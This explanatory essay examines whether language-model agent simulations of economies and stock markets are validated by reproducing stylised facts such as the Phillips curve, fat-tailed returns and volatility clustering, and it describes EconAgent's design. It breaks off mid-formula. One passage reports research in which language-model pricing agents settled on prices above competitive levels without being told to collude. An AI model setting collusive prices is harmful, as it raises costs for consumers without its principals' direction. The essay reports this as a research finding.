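# Language-Model Agents and the Stylised Facts of Markets and Economies: What They Reproduce and What That Validates

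## Stylised facts, simulated populations and language-model agents

Language-model agents are simulated people, firms or traders whose decisions come from a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Since about 2023, researchers have put hundreds or thousands of these agents into artificial economies and stock markets, let them work, spend and trade, and recorded the resulting unemployment, inflation or share prices. To judge whether the results are realistic, they usually compare them with stylised facts, which are statistical patterns that hold across many periods, countries or markets. For example, unemployment and inflation tend to move in opposite directions, and share prices make extreme moves far more often than they would if price changes followed a bell curve. The builders of a simulation count it in the simulation's favour when it shows the same patterns.

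It is less clear how much reproducing stylised facts should count towards validating a model. Since the 1990s, simulated markets with a few hand-written rules and no language model have shown many of the same patterns. These patterns are also less fixed than the word "fact" suggests.

The term "stylised fact" goes back to the economist Nicholas Kaldor, who used it from the late 1950s in work on economic growth. His examples included the steady growth of output per worker and the roughly constant ratio of capital to output. Neither holds exactly in any country, but Kaldor argued that a theorist may start from the broad tendency and ignore the exceptions, and "stylised" still has that meaning. A stylised fact usually gives the sign of a relation, sometimes its rough size, and rarely more.

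### Regularities in economies

The Phillips curve is the negative relation between unemployment and inflation. In 1958 A. W. Phillips found that British wages had risen faster in years when fewer people were out of work. Two years later Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow replaced wage growth with price inflation. Simulations use either measure. *SimCity* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) simulates a city of up to 1,000 households and tracks the rates of change of both the average wage and the GDP deflator, a price index for everything the economy produces.

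The form that many economists now write down has more in it than two variables:

$$\pi_t = \beta E_t\pi_{t+1} - \kappa(u_t - u^n_t) + \nu_t$$

Here $\pi_t$ is inflation, $E_t\pi_{t+1}$ is the inflation people expect next period, $\beta$ is a discount factor close to one, $u_t$ is unemployment, $u^n_t$ is the "natural" rate of unemployment, at which demand puts no pressure on prices, and $\nu_t$ stands for cost shocks such as a jump in the oil price. The slope, $\kappa$, measures how far inflation falls when unemployment rises by a point and nothing else changes. A scatter plot of inflation against unemployment leaves out expectations and cost shocks.

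Okun's law is the negative relation between changes in unemployment and growth of real output. In its simplest form, $\Delta u_t = a - b\,g_t$, where $u_t$ is the unemployment rate and $g_t$ is output growth. Textbook estimates of $b$ for the United States are roughly 0.4 to 0.5 in annual data, so a year of growth one percentage point above normal lowers unemployment by a little under half a point.

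Engel's law, named after the nineteenth-century statistician Ernst Engel, holds that households spend a smaller share of their income on food as their income rises. Testing it requires a simulation with more than one kind of good, and Feng and colleagues note that earlier simulations had only one. EconAgent, the best-known early economy of language-model agents, had a single good.

The Phillips curve has caused the most trouble of all these targets because its apparent slope has changed so much. *The Slope of the Phillips Curve* (Hazell, Herreño and colleagues, 2021) begins with estimates by James Stock and Mark Watson, who related the yearly change in US inflation to the gap between actual and natural unemployment. The slope was 0.67 for 1960 to 1983 and 0.03 for 2000 to early 2019. Taken literally, these estimates imply that an extra percentage point of unemployment lowered inflation by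 two thirds of a point within a year in the earlier period and by almost nothing in the later one.

Hazell and colleagues think that the early figure was misleading. In the early 1980s the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker raised interest rates sharply, unemployment shot up and inflation collapsed, which looks like a steep curve. But people were also changing their beliefs about how much inflation the central bank would tolerate. Long-run inflation expectations fell by about four percentage points between 1981 and 1986, which accounts for about two thirds of the fall in core inflation (inflation without food and energy). To separate the two effects, Hazell and colleagues compared US states with one another. All states share one central bank, so a change in beliefs about long-run policy affects all of them and cancels out of the comparison. The slope they found was already small in the early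 1980s and only halved after 1990. Without the comparison between states, the curve looks 50 to 100 times steeper before 1990 than after.

This means that a steeper or more negative slope does not necessarily make a simulation more realistic, as Feng and colleagues accept. Cost shocks also push inflation and unemployment up together, so an economy that has just been through an oil crisis may show no negative relation, or a positive one. A simulation that produces a tight, steep, downward-sloping cloud of points in every run resembles a textbook diagram more than it resembles US data since 1990.

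### Regularities in markets

Financial data are far more plentiful, and the list of regularities is longer. Most researchers take theirs from Cont (2001), in *Empirical properties of asset returns*, which collected eleven. All of them concern returns, meaning relative price changes. With $S_t$ for the price and $\Delta$ for the horizon (a minute, a day), the log return is

$$r_t = \ln(S_{t+\Delta}/S_t)$$

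Returns have fat tails: extreme values turn up more often than in a normal distribution with the same variance. The usual statistic is excess kurtosis,

$$K = \frac{\langle (r_t - \langle r \rangle)^4 \rangle}{\sigma^4} - 3$$

where the angle brackets denote averages and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. The subtraction of 3 makes $K$ zero for a normal distribution. For daily returns, *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives a typical range of 3 to 10. An alternative is to look at the tail directly. The probability of a move larger than $x$ falls roughly as $x^{-\alpha}$, and Cristelli, Pietronero and Zaccaria (2011), in *Critical Overview of Agent-Based Models for Economics*, put $\alpha$ between 2 and 4. With $\alpha = 3$, a move twice as large is eight times rarer. Under a normal distribution it would be rarer by many orders of magnitude once the moves are large.

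Kurtosis depends heavily on the horizon. *Revisiting Cont's Stylized Facts for Modern Stock Markets* (Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues, 2023) measured it for the thirty Dow Jones stocks from October 2018 to March 2019. At one minute it ranged from 10 to more than 1,000, and it fell as the horizon grew. So a simulated kurtosis of 5 is about right if one round stands for a day and much too low if it stands for a minute. Often nobody can tell how much time a round stands for. *Volatility Clustering in Financial Markets* (Cont, 2005) argues that the Santa Fe artificial stock market, a famous simulation of the 1990s, has so many free parameters that its time steps correspond to no particular length of real time.

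The returns themselves are close to unpredictable. Their autocorrelation, $\mathrm{corr}(r_t, r_{t+\tau})$, is near zero for lags $\tau$ longer than about twenty minutes, since traders who spot a pattern trade on it until it disappears. At very short lags it is negative because trades move back and forth between the slightly lower price at which dealers buy and the slightly higher one at which they sell, so a small rise tends to precede a small fall. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues found autocorrelations between −0.35 and −0.5 from one trade to the next, which vanished within a few trades.

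The size of returns is another matter. Large moves follow large moves, in either direction. Cristelli and colleagues list the ten biggest daily moves in the Standard & Poor's index between the Second World War and 1989, and five of them fall between 16 and 26 October 1987: −5.2%, −20.5%, +5.3%, +9.1% and −8.3%. Two more came within a week of each other in September 1946. This is volatility clustering, and its statistic is the autocorrelation of absolute returns:

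$$C(\tau) = \mathrm{corr}(|r_t|, |r_{t+\tau}|) \approx c/\tau^{\beta}$$

Cont's 2001 list puts $\beta$ between 0.2 and 0.4, a very slow decay. At 0.3, a quarter of the one-day correlation remains after a hundred days. Many papers instead report the persistence of a GARCH model, a standard statistical model in which today's variance depends on yesterday's variance and the size of yesterday's return. Persistence is the sum of the coefficients on those two terms. In real stock data it is usually just below 1, and the closer it is to 1, the longer a burst of volatility lasts.

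The leverage effect links the sign of a return to later volatility: prices become more volatile after they fall. The name comes from an old explanation, that a falling share price leaves a company with more debt relative to its equity. Bouchaud and Potters (2001), in *More stylized facts of financial markets*, measured the effect in daily data with

$$L(\tau) = \frac{\langle r_{t+\tau}^2\, r_t \rangle}{\langle r_t^2 \rangle^2} \approx -A e^{-\tau/T}$$

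For 437 US stocks they found $A = 1.9$, with a decay time $T$ of 69 days. For seven national stock indices $A$ was 18 and $T$ about nine days. They explained the single-stock figure without debt or psychology, by supposing that price changes scale with an average of recent prices instead of the latest one. The index figure was too large for this explanation, so they attributed it to panic when the whole market falls. Papers that use an ordinary correlation report much smaller numbers because the scale differs. *Synthetic Data for Portfolios* (2025), for example, reports a fitted value of −0.08 at a lag of one day.

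Lastly, trading volume is positively correlated with the size of returns, $\mathrm{corr}(V_t, |r_t|) > 0$, where $V_t$ is the number of shares traded. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues found a strong positive correlation for all thirty of their stocks when they measured over fixed time intervals, but it disappeared when they measured per trade or per hundred trades. Prices move more in busy minutes largely because more trades happen in them.

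Real stocks do not show all of Cont's eleven regularities either. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues found clear support for eight. The leverage effect was one of the other three, and at intraday horizons its correlations varied in sign from stock to stock. *International Financial Markets Through 150 Years* (2025) covers a far longer span and finds a generally negative correlation, but does not treat the result as definitive because the confidence interval is wide. A simulated market without a leverage effect therefore lacks a feature of daily index data, but that feature may also be absent from one-minute data for single stocks.

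### From written rules to language models

An agent-based model simulates many separate decision-makers who interact under set rules, and the researcher observes the aggregate outcome. Economists turned to such models because they were dissatisfied with the standard approach, which assumes one representative household or investor who optimises, and then solves for an equilibrium. That approach keeps the mathematics manageable, but it treats a crash as the market's response to an outside event, and Cristelli and colleagues point out that large price moves often happen without one. In an agent-based model, the agents differ in wealth, strategy or time horizon and affect one another, and prices follow from the balance of what they want to buy and sell.

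The agents' behaviour, however, has to come from somewhere. At the simplest end, so-called zero-intelligence agents place random orders within their budgets. A common step up, which Choi and Choi (2026), in *Agent-Based modeling in financial markets*, describe in their review, divides traders into fundamentalists, who expect the price to return to the asset's fundamental value (the price that its expected payments justify), and chartists, who follow trends. Traders then switch to whatever has paid off. In William Brock and Cars Hommes's version, the share of traders who use strategy $h$ next period is

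$$n_{h,t+1} = \frac{e^{\beta \Pi_{h,t}}}{\sum_j e^{\beta \Pi_{j,t}}}$$

where $\Pi_{h,t}$ is the strategy's recent profit and $\beta$ (unrelated to the $\beta$s above) sets how eagerly traders switch. Take two strategies whose profits differ by one unit. With $\beta = 1$ about 73% of traders pick the better one; with $\beta = 5$ more than 99% do, and the whole market can flip from one strategy to the other almost at once. Simulations of this family produce calm stretches, sudden bursts of volatility and fat tails.

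Models of whole economies work in a similar way. *A basic macroeconomic agent-based model for analyzing monetary regime shifts* (Peters, Neuberger and colleagues, 2022) studies banking systems with a model in which households spend their entire wages, agents expect the average of past outcomes, and no agent's rules change.

These models are unsatisfying because the modeller chose the rule that households spend everything and the value of $\beta$. A household that follows such a rule cannot respond to a rumour, a new tax or a headline unless the programmer foresaw it. A language model can take in any situation that can be described in words and return a plausible decision, and a few lines of description are enough to make one agent a cautious retired teacher and the next a young day trader. This flexibility is the main attraction of language-model agents, and Choi and Choi acknowledge it,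 though they regard the evidence so far as preliminary.

Language-model agents replace less of the hand-written part of a simulation than one might expect. In SimCity, the language model makes the households' and firms' choices, but a textbook production function fixes what firms can make from their workers and machines, and a version of the Taylor rule sets the interest rate based on inflation and output. Any aggregate pattern could come from the model's choices or from these formulas. Where the language model decides, the rule behind its choices lies in the wording of the prompt and in its training text, and is harder to inspect than a line of code.

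### One decision, step by step

SimCity, for example, advances a month at a time and stores the city's prices, wages, vacancies, interest rates and each household's savings as numbers. Each month, a perception module turns the relevant numbers into text for each household. The household gets a report on its own income and spending, and a bulletin on the city's goods prices, job market, available housing, investment returns and interest rates. It may also get a job offer that suits its skills.

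The program combines this text with a persona, which gives the household's age, education, skills and tastes, and with earlier situations and decisions from the memory module. It adds a list of the actions the household can take, each with a short description, and sends the resulting prompt to the underlying model, in this case OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini.

The answer is a structured list of named actions with parameters that specify how much of each good to buy, whether to take the job or quit the current one, where to live, and how much to save, borrow or invest. The program verifies the answer and carries it out, transferring money and goods, adding an entry to the household's record, and including the results in next month's reports for everyone else. A full population of 1,000 households produces 144,000 household-months over twelve simulated years, not counting the firms.

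A trader in a simulated stock market goes through the same loop. The text describes recent prices, news and the trader's holdings, the answer is an order to buy or sell, and a matching rule turns all the orders into the next price.

Two features of this loop are absent from simulations with written rules. The same prompt can produce different answers because the model samples its words at random, so a single run is weak evidence. The model also sometimes returns something absurd. Feng and colleagues mention a price changed by several orders of magnitude. Such errors are rare in any one decision but likely to happen at least once over hundreds of rounds, and they added simple checks to block them. The checks are sensible, but they are also hand-written rules, and in a market simulation a rule that blocks extreme orders would directly affect how fat the tails of the returns are.

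### Stand-ins for people and models of AI traders

Researchers build these populations for two purposes and do not always state which they have in mind. The older purpose is to stand in for people. An economist cannot impose a tax on a country just to see how households would respond, so language-model households take the place of real ones. Much of the early work, which Choi and Choi survey, ran classic human-subject experiments on language models. John Horton, for instance, gave models versions of the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say, and found patterns that resembled human concern for fairness.

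The other purpose is to study AI agents that handle money, such as AI traders, rather than to use language models as stand-ins for people. The aim is to learn what happens to a market when a growing share of its participants run on language models, perhaps on the same few.

The same result can be a defect or a useful finding, depending on what it is used to study. Choi and Choi describe an experiment by Sara Fish and colleagues in which language models set prices for competing firms. The models often settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and small changes in the wording of the prompt changed how high those prices were. This sensitivity is a defect if the experiment is used as evidence about human managers, whose pricing should not depend on such changes, but it is one of the experiment's most useful findings about pricing software.

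A match with human data therefore matters mainly when agents are used as stand-ins for people. Agents meant to represent AI traders should instead be compared with the records of AI systems that actually trade. A simulated market that violated half of Cont's list might still accurately represent a market full of AI traders.

Market data needs some care when treated as "human data", even when the agents are meant to stand in for people. In the mid-1990s the typical gap between trades in a Dow stock was about 23 seconds. By the period that Ratliff-Crain and colleagues studied, it was about 0.0007 seconds, too fast for people to decide on each trade. Automated systems did much of the trading, yet eight of the eleven regularities still appeared. This makes it harder to treat those eight as signs of human thinking.

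## How a match with the facts is tested and what passing can show

Economists were arguing about how to test agent-based models well before language models arrived, and most of their distinctions also apply to language-model agents. Windrum, Fagiolo and Moneta (2007), in *Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models*, start from the idea that an unknown real-world process generates the data economists observe. A model contains a much simpler process, and validating the model means judging how well the simple process represents the real one. Nobody can observe the real process directly, and while a researcher can run a simulated economy a thousand times with different random draws, there is only one record of US inflation to compare the results with.

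Tesfatsion's *Empirical Validation and Verification of Agent-Based Models* divides validation into four parts. Input validation concerns the simulation's inputs, such as starting wealth, tax rates and the size of random shocks. Process validation, or mechanism validation, concerns the decisions and interactions inside the simulation. Descriptive output validation compares the results with the data that guided the building of the model. Predictive output validation compares them with data that the researcher held back or that did not exist yet.

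In a simulated city like SimCity, a realistic spread of incomes that the builders gave to households would be an input. Researchers could test the mechanism by checking whether simulated households split a pay rise between spending and saving as real households do in survey records. A downward-sloping Phillips curve is an output, and it would become a prediction only if the simulation forecast unemployment for a year whose data its builders had not seen.

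In older models the rules of behaviour were inputs too, so *Validation of Agent-Based Models in Economics and Finance* (Fagiolo, Guerini and colleagues, 2017) discusses laboratory experiments under input validation. An experimenter observes how people decide, and the modeller writes a rule that fits. A language-model agent has no written rule to check beforehand, so researchers have to run the simulation, collect the agent's decisions and compare them with those of people in the same position.

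A simulation can match a market's statistics perfectly without modelling how traders behave. *Get Real*, by Vyetrenko, Byrd and colleagues, discusses how trading firms often test strategies by replaying the recorded orders of a past day. The prices match the statistics of the real market because they are the real prices. But if a pension fund tests a large sale in this replay, the recorded orders stay the same, whereas in a real market the price would fall.

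### From a likeness on a chart to a forecast

Fagiolo and colleagues use a scale that Robert Axtell and Joshua Epstein proposed in 1994 for how closely a model matches reality. At Level 0 the model is a caricature. At Level 1 its aggregate patterns agree qualitatively with real ones, at Level 2 they agree quantitatively, and at Level 3 the agreement extends to individual agents. Journals expect at least Level 1 from agent-based models in economics and finance, and reproducing stylised facts is the easiest way to reach it.

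The loosest tests compare two charts by eye or check the sign of a correlation. For the Phillips curve, a simulation passes if unemployment and inflation are negatively correlated, which would happen in about half of all runs even if nothing in the simulation linked them. Significance tests help less than they seem to, because both series move slowly, and unrelated slow-moving series often correlate strongly by chance.

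Moment matching is stricter. A moment, in this usage, is any number that summarises a series, such as its kurtosis or the autocorrelation of absolute returns at a lag of ten days. In the method of simulated moments, the researcher runs the model with parameters $\theta$, computes the simulated moments $m_{sim}(\theta)$, compares them with the real ones $m_{data}$, and searches for the parameters that minimise

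$$J(\theta) = \big(m_{sim}(\theta) - m_{data}\big)^\top W \big(m_{sim}(\theta) - m_{data}\big)$$

The matrix $W$ sets how much each moment counts, and usually gives more weight to those that can be estimated precisely from the data. Fagiolo and colleagues point out that the choice of moments is arbitrary and that different choices can lead to different estimates. The search takes a lot of computation because every candidate $\theta$ needs many runs.

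The moment coverage ratio measures how often a model's runs resemble the real market, which a small $J$ does not show. *Structural Stochastic Volatility in Asset Pricing Dynamics* (Franke and Westerhoff, 2011) uses it to compare several models of traders. A run succeeds if every moment falls inside the confidence interval around its real value, and the ratio is the share of runs that succeed. Models with a herding component did best. With nine moments, 95% intervals and, for simplicity, no dependence between the moments, even a perfect model would succeed in only $0.95^9$, or 63%, of runs. A single run that matches every moment could therefore be luck, and a single run that misses one is only weak evidence against the model.

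Moments also ignore much of the order of the values in a series. Fagiolo and colleagues describe an alternative by Francesco Lamperti, a co-author, which compares the patterns that series trace over time. It divides the range of each series into a few bands, five by default, and replaces every value with the number of its band. A window then slides along the series and records short sequences of these numbers, called "words", so that 12 stands for a rise from the lowest band to the next. The distance between the real and the simulated series is the difference between their word frequencies, added up over words of several lengths and corrected for bias. Lamperti tested the method on artificial series whose true source he knew. It picked the right one of nine simple time-series models 88% of the time, against 55% for mean squared error and 22% for a comparison of variances. Its lead was smallest,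 67% against 58% for mean squared error, for random walks whose volatility changed partway through, which are probably the series in his test that most resemble share prices.

Guerini and Moneta (2016), in *A Method for Agent-Based Models Validation*, compare the causal relationships in real and simulated data. They fit the same statistical model to both, with each variable depending on past values of all the variables, and then use search algorithms to infer which variables cause which. Suppose investment and output rise together both in the data and in a simulation, but investment leads in the data and output leads in the simulation. This test should catch the difference, which a correlation test would miss. The method assumes that the algorithms infer causes correctly. It also uses aggregates, so it doesn't show whether individual households or firms behave realistically.

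Of these tests, forecasting data that were not used to build the model is the hardest to pass by tuning. Choi and Choi classify six agent-based models or families of models by the evidence behind them, and only one, a 2023 model by Sebastian Poledna and colleagues, had been tested this way. It forecast the main aggregates of the Austrian economy about as accurately as two standard tools, vector autoregressions and the equilibrium models that central banks use. Other researchers have since adapted it to Canada and Italy. Financial forecasts are harder because traders who discover a predictable pattern exploit it until it weakens. Recall further complicates tests of language-model agents, because the "unseen" data may be in the underlying model's training text.

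Researchers mostly use the looser tests, partly because of how they build these models. In what Windrum and colleagues call indirect calibration, the modeller picks some stylised facts, writes a model with reasonably realistic behaviour, keeps only the parameter values that reproduce the facts, and studies the remaining versions to learn what causes the facts. This works if the facts are specific enough to rule out most parameter values. If they are very general, nearly every version passes and the method explains nothing. Choi and Choi add that reproducing a fact cannot validate a model if the modeller used that fact to tune it.

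### Why one pattern can have several causes

In 1999 Thomas Lux and Michele Marchesi published an artificial market that became a standard example of how interaction between traders can produce realistic prices. Its traders are fundamentalists, optimistic chartists or pessimistic chartists. Chartists change their mood according to their majority opinion and the recent price trend, and traders switch between chartism and fundamentalism according to which has been more profitable. News changes the fundamental value by normally distributed amounts, yet price changes have fat tails and clustered volatility. This happens because the share of chartists occasionally grows large enough to destabilise the market, until fundamentalists pull the price back.

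*Why a Simple Herding Model May Generate the Stylized Facts* (Franke and Westerhoff, 2011) gets similar daily returns from a simpler model with two types of trader, chartists and fundamentalists. Traders herd towards whichever type is popular, but quickly return to fundamentalism when the price strays too far from fundamental value. Volatility varies mainly because each chartist's demand is noisier than each fundamentalist's, so prices swing more when there are more chartists.

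Unlike the traders in both of these accounts, zero-intelligence agents have nothing like a psychology. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder put computer traders into a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both call out prices and trade when the prices meet. The traders called out random prices but could not trade at a loss, so a buyer never bid more than the good was worth to them and a seller never asked less than it had cost. These markets captured nearly all the possible gains from trade, about as much as markets of human traders and much more than markets of random traders without the ban on losses. The auction rules and the ban were enough to produce most of this efficiency, which economists had taken as a sign of rational trading.

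In 2005, Doyne Farmer, Paolo Patelli and Ilija Zovko applied the idea to eleven stocks on the London Stock Exchange. They measured how often traders placed and cancelled orders, then built a model in which both happen at random at those rates. The model accounted for 96% of the differences between stocks in the spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, and for 76% of the differences in how quickly prices wander. Vyetrenko and colleagues cite other work in which zero-intelligence agents reproduced fat tails and long-lasting dependence in returns.

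If zero-intelligence agents, which trade at random, can reproduce a fact, then strategic behaviour is not needed to produce it. Finding that fact in a simulation is therefore no evidence that the simulated agents are strategic, or human-like in any other respect. The stronger conclusion drawn from such results, that the fact must come from the market's mechanism and not from strategic behaviour, goes a little too far, because strategic behaviour could still produce the same fact in real markets by another route.

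If herding produces fat tails and fat tails appear, herding is one possible explanation among several. Philosophers call this problem the under-determination of theory by data, and econometricians call it the identification problem. Robert Marks, in a paper included in Tesfatsion's guide, argues that a simulation can prove that a set of rules is sufficient for a pattern but in general cannot prove that those rules are necessary. After comparing about a dozen well-known market models, including the Lux–Marchesi model, Cristelli and colleagues similarly judged that there were too few known stylised facts to determine which model was best.

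A failed test is ambiguous too. Windrum and colleagues invoke the Duhem–Quine thesis, which holds that every test of a hypothesis also tests auxiliary assumptions. Suppose a market of language-model traders fails a test because its returns have thin tails. The traders may be too cautious, the matching rule may dampen price moves, or one round may correspond to a month rather than the day the researcher assumed.

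If a simulated economy's production function computes output from the number of people at work, output and unemployment must move in opposite directions, so Okun's law may appear whatever the households decide.

### How much a pass is worth

A made-up example with Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Suppose that a researcher gives a 30% probability to the hypothesis that a simulation's agents are human-like in the relevant way, and that human-like agents would pass a certain test 90% of the time. The probability after a pass is

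$$P(H \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + q \times 0.7}$$

where $q$ is the probability that agents pass without being human-like. If behaviour-free agents, which decide at random or by some mechanical rule, pass 85% of the time, a pass moves the 30% to about 31%. If they pass only 10% of the time, it moves the 30% to about 79%. The human-like agents do equally well on both tests, so the difference comes entirely from $q$, which a researcher can find out only by running the behaviour-free agents.

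Failing the hard test is also more informative than failing the easy one. It lowers the figure for an agent population from 30% to below 5%, while failing the easy test lowers it only to 22%.

Testing a model against more stylised facts strengthens the evidence for it less than the number of facts suggests, because the facts tend to occur together. If ten facts were independent and behaviour-free agents passed each test half the time, they would pass all ten only about once in a thousand runs. In practice, a market with bursts of volatility will usually have fat tails as well, since mixing calm and turbulent periods produces more extreme returns than a bell curve with the same variance. Passing both tests is therefore little more evidence than passing one.

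The example also treats random behaviour as the only alternative to human-like behaviour. Language-model agents could differ from people in many other ways, such as following the economics textbooks in their training data or all reacting identically to the same headline. If such agents would pass the test, a random baseline underestimates $q$, and 79% is too high.

### Friedman, Lucas and the purpose of a model

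Some economists would object that the realism of the agents does not matter. In a 1953 essay, Milton Friedman argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions and not by the realism of its assumptions. In his best-known example, one can predict an expert billiard player's shots well by assuming that the player solves the equations of motion before each one, although no player does. By the same reasoning, it would not matter whether a language model decides how much to save in anything like the way a household does, as long as the simulated savings rate is right.

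Windrum and colleagues call this position instrumentalism, the view that theories are tools for prediction and need not describe the world. They note that mainstream economists have never followed it consistently, since a real instrumentalist would change any assumption, including that people are rational, if doing so improved forecasts.

Friedman's argument supports stylised-fact matching less than it may seem to, because he meant predictions about things the theorist had not already used to build the theory. If designers adjusted a simulation until a Phillips curve appeared, the simulation has not predicted the curve, so it has not passed his test either.

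Robert Lucas raised the more serious difficulty in 1976. He argued that past statistical relations are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. The Phillips curve was a prime example. A government looking at 1960s data might have decided to accept more inflation in return for lower unemployment. But people would come to expect the higher inflation and build it into wages and prices. In the equation of the previous section, if expected inflation rises from 2% to 5% and $\beta$ is close to one, actual inflation is about three points higher at every level of unemployment. The old curve would therefore have predicted the policy's effects wrongly, even though it fitted the past data well.

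Friedman and Lucas disagree less than this suggests, since both care about predictions. Lucas's point is that a model with the wrong mechanism can predict well while policy stays the same and then fail when policy changes. So the evidence a simulation needs depends on its purpose.

If the purpose is illustration, a modeller only has to show that some mechanism can produce a pattern. Reproducing the pattern is then the right test, provided the modeller also shows that the pattern disappears without the mechanism. Lux and Marchesi's market model is useful as an illustration, whether or not real traders switch between camps as its traders do.

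If the purpose is forecasting, Friedman's standard is appropriate. The simulation should beat, or at least match, simpler statistical models on data its builders did not use, but its agents may be quite unrealistic.

A policy experiment needs much more. Choi and Choi want the model to agree with data about individuals as well as aggregates, to let agents adapt to the policy, and to give stable conclusions under other plausible assumptions about behaviour. Where a similar policy has been tried before, the simulation should reproduce the direction of what happened. Windrum and colleagues report a practical criterion from an anonymous referee, that validation has succeeded if all the models still consistent with the data give the same answer to the policy question. For example, a tax on share trades might drive profit-seeking chartists out of one model and calm its market, while zero-intelligence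 traders in another model, who pay no attention to profit, would go on trading as before. If both models match the return statistics, we cannot use those statistics to tell whether the tax would work.

Lucas's argument applies most strongly to simulated households with fixed rules, so the ability of language-model agents to react to a new law is probably the best reason to use them in policy experiments. But this ability does not show that they react as people do. Testing that requires evidence of how people responded to policy changes, such as what households did with an earlier tax rebate. Years of data in which policy hardly changed contain very little such evidence.

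### How researchers validate language-model simulations in practice

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed how far published work with language-model agents meets such standards. They searched a bibliographic database in March 2025, followed up references, and kept 35 studies that aim to reproduce human social behaviour with several interacting language-model agents. Most of these concern conversation, social media or small simulated towns, and few involve markets.

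Larooij and Törnberg looked in 35 studies for validation that fits the model's purpose, rests on human data or on experimental benchmarks fixed in advance, and holds over several runs. Subjective assessment was the main method in 22 of the studies and the only one in 15. Often the researchers or paid online workers judged whether the agents' behaviour was believable. Some researchers had a language model do the judging, which Larooij and Törnberg regard as circular. Most of the studies reported a single run.

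As their main technique, 14 studies compared their results with well-known social patterns, 12 relied on the judgement of people or language models, and 12 used data from real people (a few studies had more than one main technique). Comparison with well-known patterns is the most similar of these to the stylised-fact test. Larooij and Törnberg class it as typically subjective, because the studies seldom measure how close the match is. They also warn that the pattern a language model seems to produce may already be described in its training data.

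When researchers compared agents with human data, they tended to find differences that casual inspection had missed. For instance, language-model agents wrote longer and more polite messages than people, and in a simulation of Reddit, early likes and dislikes swayed them more strongly than they sway people. Larooij and Törnberg also found simulations that matched people on features that mattered little to the simulation's purpose. If a simulation is meant to show how a recommendation algorithm affects users, a realistic writing style is little help, and the researchers should check what users share and whom they follow.

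Cost is part of the explanation. Larooij and Törnberg's review prices a modest simulation in which 100 agents each interact ten times per step for 100 steps. With 100 words or word fragments in and out per interaction, one run cost $5 on OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025. Trying every combination of ten values for each of two parameters, with ten repetitions each, takes 1,000 runs and costs $5,000. A run on the larger GPT-4.1 cost $100, so the same 1,000 runs would cost $100,000 (the review gives half a million, which does not follow from its own prices). Prices change quickly, but researchers also tend to want better models and larger populations, so they may still be tempted to report one run.

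Larooij and Törnberg argue that people can learn from simple models, such as Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods, because they can trace how the result comes about, and from detailed empirical models because these fit the data. They conclude that language-model simulations so far offer neither advantage and may be most useful for trying out ideas early in a project.

This seems somewhat too pessimistic about what the simulations can teach. Researchers cannot read the rule inside a language model, but they can replace one part of the simulation at a time and see whether the result survives. The review found that about half of the studies included some objective comparison with outside evidence, which is more than older agent-based models usually offered. One person did all the classifying, so the exact numbers deserve less weight than the overall picture. Economic simulations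 have an advantage because real markets and economies supply plenty of data and researchers largely agree on which statistics to compute. This helps researchers test a simulation's outputs but does little to help them test the mechanism that produces those outputs.

### Prompts as hidden parameters

Larooij and Törnberg found that nearly all the studies used off-the-shelf language models, without further training on data about the people they were supposed to represent. Researchers calibrated the models by rewriting the prompt, generally to make the agents more believable.

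Readers of a conventional model can count its free parameters, compare that number with the number of moments the model has to match, and discount the fit accordingly, since a model with enough free parameters can fit almost anything. A prompt has no such count. The modeller chooses whether to call the agent "cautious" or "prudent", whether to mention inflation before or after wages, how many past months to include, which personas to write and which underlying model to use. Each of these choices can change the results, as with the pricing agents in the previous section, whose collusion varied with small changes in wording. The published paper normally contains only the final version of the prompt and setup.

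In the earlier example, behaviour-free agents pass the demanding test 10% of the time. Suppose a team tries up to ten prompts and stops when one passes. If each prompt amounts to an independent draw, behaviour-free agents have a 65% chance of passing at least once, and human-like agents are almost certain to pass. The probability that agents that pass are human-like then falls from 79% to about 40%. Real prompts are not independent draws, and a team may have good reasons for a rewrite, such as an agent that misread its bank balance. But a reader who sees only the final prompt cannot tell whether the team corrected a misunderstanding or kept trying prompts until one produced the right curve.

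The remedies are the same as for any flexible model. Choi and Choi advise modellers to decide before calibration which facts to use for tuning and which to reserve for testing. For language-model agents, that would mean settling the prompts without looking at the reserved facts, reporting the versions that did not work, and rerunning the simulation with paraphrased prompts. If the simulated Phillips curve disappears when "cautious" is replaced with "prudent", it depended on the wording and is little evidence of how households behave.

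## Simulated economies and the Phillips curve

*Large Language Model-Empowered Agents for Simulating Macroeconomic Activities* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2023) simulated an economy of 100 households over 240 months, with GPT-3.5 making every household's decisions. The simulation became known as EconAgent, from the title of the version published in 2024, and researchers who build such economies still compare their results with it. Its main result was a Phillips curve that nobody had written into the rules. Researchers disagree about whether EconAgent really has one, and the answer depends partly on how unemployment is defined in an economy without employers.

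### Two decisions a month

Each household starts with a name, an age and a job. Ages follow the distribution of the US population aged 18 to 60 in 2018. Wages follow a Pareto distribution fitted to US incomes from the same year, in which a few people earn far more than the rest. GPT-3.5 generated the names, along with ten job titles for each tenth of the wage distribution.

Each month the household returns two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is its willingness to work. The second is the share of its wealth (savings plus that month's income) that it wants to spend on "essential goods", the only thing for sale. The program uses the first number as the probability in a random draw that decides whether the household works, so a household that always answers 0.95 does not work in about one month out of twenty.

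A simulated household that does not work earns nothing, and is told in its next prompt that it "became unemployed" and invited to take a job. Li and colleagues chose this wording to make the model notice the risk of unemployment and become more inclined to work. They also put typical economic terms into the prompts so that the model would apply economic principles. This may well produce more sensible answers, but it also encourages textbook ones, and real households do not receive monthly briefings like these.

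The memory module inserts last month's description and the household's answer into the new prompt. At the end of each quarter, the program shows the model that quarter's exchanges and asks for its conclusions about the labour, consumption and financial markets. One household concluded that the labour market had "experienced deflation" and that the household should plan its finances carefully.

### One month in numbers

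The program works out everything else with formulas. A working household always puts in 168 hours, so the month's output is

$$S = 168\,A \sum_j l_j$$

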